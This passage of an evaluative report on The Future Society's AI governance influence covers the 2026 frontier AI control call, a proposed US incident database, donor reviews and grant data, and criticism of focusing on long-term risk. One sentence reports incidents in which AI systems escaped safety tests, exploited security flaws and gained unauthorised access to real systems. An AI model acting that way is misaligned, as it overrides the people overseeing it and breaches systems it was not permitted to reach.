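Governments moved closer to the campaign's position in September 2026. On 7 September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked governments to agree on red lines and establish independent verification of AI safety, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). On 22 September, a year after the campaign's launch, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), they want companies to be required to test models before release and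 give qualified outside experts enough access to assess them, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to consider creating a body to set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds.

Outside the EU, the Call is the text that most closely matches TFS's work. The London experts had supported mandatory independent testing, the Roundtable had made incidents a priority, and the campaign had proposed both an international verification body and a joint statement by willing states. The Call falls short of the plan because it doesn't launch treaty negotiations. Two days later, TFS, CeSIA and AI Safety Connect welcomed it but urged governments to start negotiating thresholds immediately. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026) also asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI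 systems improve themselves, until it can be done safely.

The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were not among the original signatories. This is a serious gap because most companies building the most advanced models are American or Chinese.

It is unclear how many countries signed because of the campaign, which says it engaged with diplomats from over twenty countries. Its workshops included representatives from the EU, the UK, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark. The European Commission, Singapore and Canada signed the September statement at the outset, while the UK, India and Japan did not. This tiny sample gives no sign that sending someone to a workshop made a government more likely to sign.

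Events may have mattered more than campaigning. The signatories cited recent cases in which AI systems had escaped safety tests, exploited security flaws and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and these incidents could have alarmed governments on their own. A year of workshops may still have given diplomats a set of demands to use when they wanted one. Norway's prime minister headed the list of signatories and the Dutch government published the statement, so officials in those countries may know whether TFS's proposals influenced the text.

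The original deadline is only weeks away, but on 24 November the UN secretary-general was asking for safeguards on a timetable that runs well into 2027, according to the headline of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

### Rwanda and the United States

Rwanda's cabinet approved a national AI policy on 20 April 2023, and TFS says it supported the drafting. Helping to write a government's policy is more direct influence than speaking at a summit. However, the government decided what to keep, and it might have adopted a similar policy with another adviser. Measuring TFS's contribution would require comparing its drafts with the approved text.

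In the United States, TFS has answered government requests for comment and joined a consortium on AI safety measurement at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also wants a national database of AI incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a plan that would require companies to report deaths, disruption to critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near-misses and operational failures would be voluntary. TFS compares this to aviation, where investigators look for a common cause behind several accidents so that other companies can avoid it.

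Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told Bloomberg Government that overly broad requirements would burden companies and collect information of little use. He preferred a narrower focus on critical incidents, which is close to the mandatory part of TFS's plan. He also warned that reports could expose companies to lawsuits. TFS replied that taking part would help a company show in court that it had acted reasonably. That may be true if the company fixes a reported problem, but if it doesn't, the report could be damaging evidence against it.

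TFS was not the first to propose a database. A 2024 U.S. Senate bill would have created a voluntary public one for AI security and safety incidents. In April 2024, the Center for Data Innovation's *Tracking AI Incidents and Vulnerabilities* called for better tracking of weaknesses in AI models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan already supported planning for AI incidents when Bloomberg Government reported on TFS's proposal in December 2025. The White House and Commerce Department did not respond to Bloomberg Government's questions. TFS would have a stronger claim to influence if Washington created a database with mandatory reports for the categories TFS named, because the Senate bill is the more obvious precedent for a voluntary one.

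## What do funders, commentators and critics say of its impact?

Few outsiders have assessed TFS in public. The most favourable, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, credits it with much of the AI Act's attention to the most capable models, but he relies on sources he doesn't name. Several donors have funded TFS more than once, so some informed people evidently think well of it, although grants mainly reflect what donors expect of future work. The main criticisms concern TFS's field and funders rather than TFS itself.

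### Mowshowitz's reviews

Mowshowitz writes a newsletter about AI and has served three times as a "recommender", or grant evaluator, for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which directs most of its money to work on AI risk. After the 2024 round he published a guide for donors, *The Big Nonprofits Post* (Mowshowitz, 2024), which gave TFS a "High" confidence rating. He had seen "credible sources" say that TFS does good work and substantially helped to make the AI Act "at least care at all about frontier general AI". He dislikes the Act but thinks it could easily have been much worse, hurting AI development while doing almost nothing for safety.

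A year later, Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, kept the rating and repeated the passage. He cites no new source for the claim about the Act, so the repetition doesn't confirm it. He added that TFS had substantially improved the Code of Practice, which he thought others had neglected. He also raised his estimate of how much money TFS could use from $250,000–$2 million to more than $2 million.

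A "High" rating means Mowshowitz has enough information to be confident that a group is at least a good choice for a donor. It doesn't measure influence. In 2025 he gave it to half of the 14 groups he listed under AI policy and diplomacy. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, got "Low" even though three named people, including a former adviser to the prime minister, had vouched for its influence. Mowshowitz worried about its size and thought its demands might be too moderate. His guide also contains no bad reviews, because he leaves out any group he considers a poor use of money.

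He had better evidence for some other groups. He says he confirmed from private information that the Effective Institutions Project, which advises on AI governance, had helped improve safety practices at a major AI company. In 2024 he wrote that he himself knew about some of SaferAI's behind-the-scenes work. For TFS he only reports what others say. Their accounts would deserve far more weight if they were negotiators who watched TFS change a clause than if they were friends of TFS repeating what its staff had told them.

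Mowshowitz's testimony is still some evidence, because he follows AI policy closely and private sources may know of conversations with officials that aren't reflected in published drafts. But the claim about the Act is very broad. Parliament had already written duties for foundation models into its text by June 2023, so the sources would need to say whom TFS had persuaded before then.

The claim about the Code is narrower and should be easier to check. Donors may have neglected the Code, but many groups were trying to change it, including AI Standards Lab, which Mowshowitz recommends in the same guide.

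Mowshowitz calls the fund's process "highly time constrained", says he had to rely on rules of thumb, and tells readers to assume that groups he didn't already know got less attention than they deserved.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF recommends grants, and wealthy donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, pay for them. It uses the S-Process, or "simulation process". For each application, every recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at different levels of funding. The estimates usually fall as a group gets more money, because it pays for its best plans first. In the version that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes, an algorithm lets the recommenders take turns directing money to wherever they think the next dollar would do the most good. They discuss the results and revise their estimates. The donor separately sets how much to defer to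 each recommender and can adjust the final grants.

A group can do well in this process and still get nothing from a particular recommender. For example, a recommender with $1 million to allocate might score the next dollar at 10 for one group and 9 for TFS. If the first group's score stays above 9 until it has received the whole million, TFS gets nothing despite ranking second.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations for 2025 included $336,000 for TFS, all of it from the Freedom Track. This was about 1% of the total, which was $34.33 million, including about $29 million for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Three of the fund's twelve recommenders sat on the Freedom Track, three on the Fairness Track and six on the Main Track, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

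| Group | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Averaged recommender | Total | Part that depends on outside donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 | $696,000 |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | $400,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $400,000 | None |
| The Future Society | $0 | $336,000 | $0 | $0 | $336,000 | None |
| SaferAI | $0 | $307,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $311,000 | $111,000 |

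The totals are a poor way to rank these groups. Most of GovAI's money was a matching pledge of 25 cents for each dollar it raised elsewhere, so it had to raise almost $2.8 million to collect the full amount. Only $60,000 of GovAI's money was unconditional, compared with $336,000 for TFS. Applicants that chose to receive matching pledges got a boost in the S-Process.

It was also common for a track to give an applicant nothing. Thirty applicants on the fund's list got money from just one track and none from the averaged recommender. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity group, which received $754,000 from the Main Track. Once one track has funded a group's most urgent plans, giving that group another dollar is worth less to the other funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it designed the process to favour groups that at least one recommender is excited about, and that the results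 don't represent the recommenders' average opinion.

The zeros suggest that support for TFS was narrow. None of the nine recommenders on the other two tracks ended up directing money to it, and it received nothing under the average of all twelve. But the support it had was strong, since TFS received the most money of the 17 applicants that only the Freedom Track funded.

Mowshowitz sat on that track, with the AI ethics researcher Nell Watson and someone who chose to remain anonymous. The fund doesn't publish how much each person recommended, so he could have been responsible for all of TFS's grant or none of it. His 2025 guide draws on what he learned as a recommender in 2024 and 2025. The favourable review and the grant may therefore reflect one person's judgement rather than two independent endorsements.

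Mowshowitz also received an unconditional gift of $200,000 from the donor, Tallinn, in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. There is no sign that this affected what he wrote about TFS, but it is another reason not to treat the reviewer and funder as unconnected.

TFS did better in the latest round, for which the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million. Tallinn gave TFS $42,000 plus a matching pledge of $150,000, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, added $277,000. The total could reach $469,000, compared with $826,000 for GovAI and $281,000 for the Simon Institute. SaferAI isn't on the 2026 list, but it may not have applied. TFS can therefore attract a second large donor, though Moskovitz's money came through the same process as Tallinn's.

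### Grants from a peer and other donors

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), one of the three groups most comparable to TFS, has also funded it. FLI announced grants of $365,000 in December 2023 and $120,000 in April 2024. Both were for general support, so TFS could decide how to spend the money.

The 2023 grant came out of SFF's S-Process, in which FLI was a donor alongside Tallinn. It therefore partly reflects the judgement of SFF's six recommenders that year, and it can't count as a separate endorsement by FLI's staff. FLI funded only four groups in that round, and TFS received the second-largest amount, while Tallinn gave TFS just $11,000. The two donors are closely connected, since Tallinn co-founded FLI.

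FLI has staff in Brussels who worked on the same law and could see whether TFS was useful. But FLI also has an interest in its grantees' success, which reflects well on its own choices. If both groups count the same clause as an achievement, adding their claims together would exaggerate what donors got for their money.

TFS's blueprint proposed the graded duties that FLI had opposed, so the grants don't show that TFS was following FLI's instructions. FLI announced its first grant on 6 December, two days before the negotiations ended, so the money probably came too late to pay for the blueprint.

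Earlier donors were more varied. According to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles nonprofits, they included the Mozilla Foundation and the Jain Family Institute.

| Year | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €101,592 |
| 2021 | Minderoo Foundation | €74,075 |
| 2022 | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | $250,000 |
| 2023 | FLI | $365,000 |
| 2023 | Jaan Tallinn | $11,000 |
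| 2024 | FLI | $120,000 |
| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | $97,000 |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $336,000 |
| 2026 | Jaan Tallinn | $42,000, plus up to $150,000 in matching funds |
| 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $277,000 |

This list is far from complete, since the two grants from 2024 equal only about 6% of TFS's income that year.

None of these donors' announcements contains or cites a formal evaluation of TFS's impact. InfluenceWatch doesn't provide one either. For example, it reports that TFS helped Ghana and Tunisia develop AI policies in 2022, but its source is TFS's own annual report.

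### Do funders know what works?

Some people in AI safety, including rejected applicants, complain that the field's funders judge governance grants without formal criteria. Many government programmes and charitable foundations publish a scoring sheet in advance. A housing programme might earn points for providing as many flats as it had promised, and an evaluator who wanted to favour a programme that fell short would have to misstate the result or explain the exception. Without such a sheet, evaluators can come to favour the people and kinds of work they already know.

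Donors to TFS also get little feedback on whether their grants worked. Someone who pays for mosquito nets can check whether malaria fell, but nobody can observe a disaster that the AI Act prevented, so a TFS donor may never learn whether a grant was a mistake.

The S-Process partly addresses this complaint, because recommenders have to put numbers on their views and defend them to one another. But each number is still a personal judgement, and two recommenders can mean different things by "good". Defenders of informal judgement reply that fixed targets distort behaviour. For example, if a funder rewards meetings with officials, groups will arrange pointless ones. They add that a common scoring sheet might exclude an unusual group that one well-informed person rightly supports. Critics answer that funders can score the quality of meetings as well as their number, and can overrule the total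 if they give a reason.

This complaint is about funders, not TFS. But it weakens the grants as evidence of influence, because outsiders can't tell whether the recommenders were rewarding past results, promising staff or opinions they shared. A scoring sheet would help only if it measured influence rather than activity.

### Does long-term risk get too much attention?

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the social effects of algorithms, has a more basic objection. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) argues that attention to hypothetical superintelligence distorts policy. It accepts that long-term risks matter, but objects to the common practice of ranking them by multiplying the chance of human extinction by an almost infinite number of future people. Even a 1% chance then outweighs any present harm, so discrimination and other violations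 of rights always come second.

They call this precision false because the 1% is a personal guess about something that has never happened, unlike the known odds of a coin toss. They also think the method overlooks slower routes to catastrophe. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy until governments could no longer cooperate against a serious threat. They concede that establishing how common this bias is would take empirical research.

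Loi and colleagues name FLI and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded largely by Moskovitz, as influential organisations in AI policy. They don't name TFS, but their criticism is relevant to it because TFS has taken money from FLI and Moskovitz and helps run a campaign for red lines on dangers such as loss of human control.

TFS doesn't fit well with their argument that a focus on extinction suits technology companies because it doesn't threaten current profits. TFS wanted binding duties for models already on the market, and companies including Google opposed the compute measure TFS recommended. Its researchers have also criticized the Act over privacy and equity.

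The objection is stronger against reserving the heaviest duties for the most capable models. A simple system that wrongly cuts off people's welfare payments can do great harm while falling far below any compute threshold. The Act covers many such systems under its separate rules for high-risk uses, but TFS's tiers don't protect the people affected.

TFS's defenders could reply that some measures serve both causes. Independent testing can reveal discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities, and an incident database can record both. Loi and colleagues agree that the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other, but think cooperation breaks down once one side holds that extinction outweighs everything else. The two sides therefore disagree about whether concern over long-term risk takes political attention away from present harms or brings new attention to AI regulation. The AI Act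 is some evidence for the second view, since it regulates both high-risk uses and models with systemic risk. But negotiators might have strengthened the protections against present harms if they had spent less of autumn 2023 arguing about general-purpose models.
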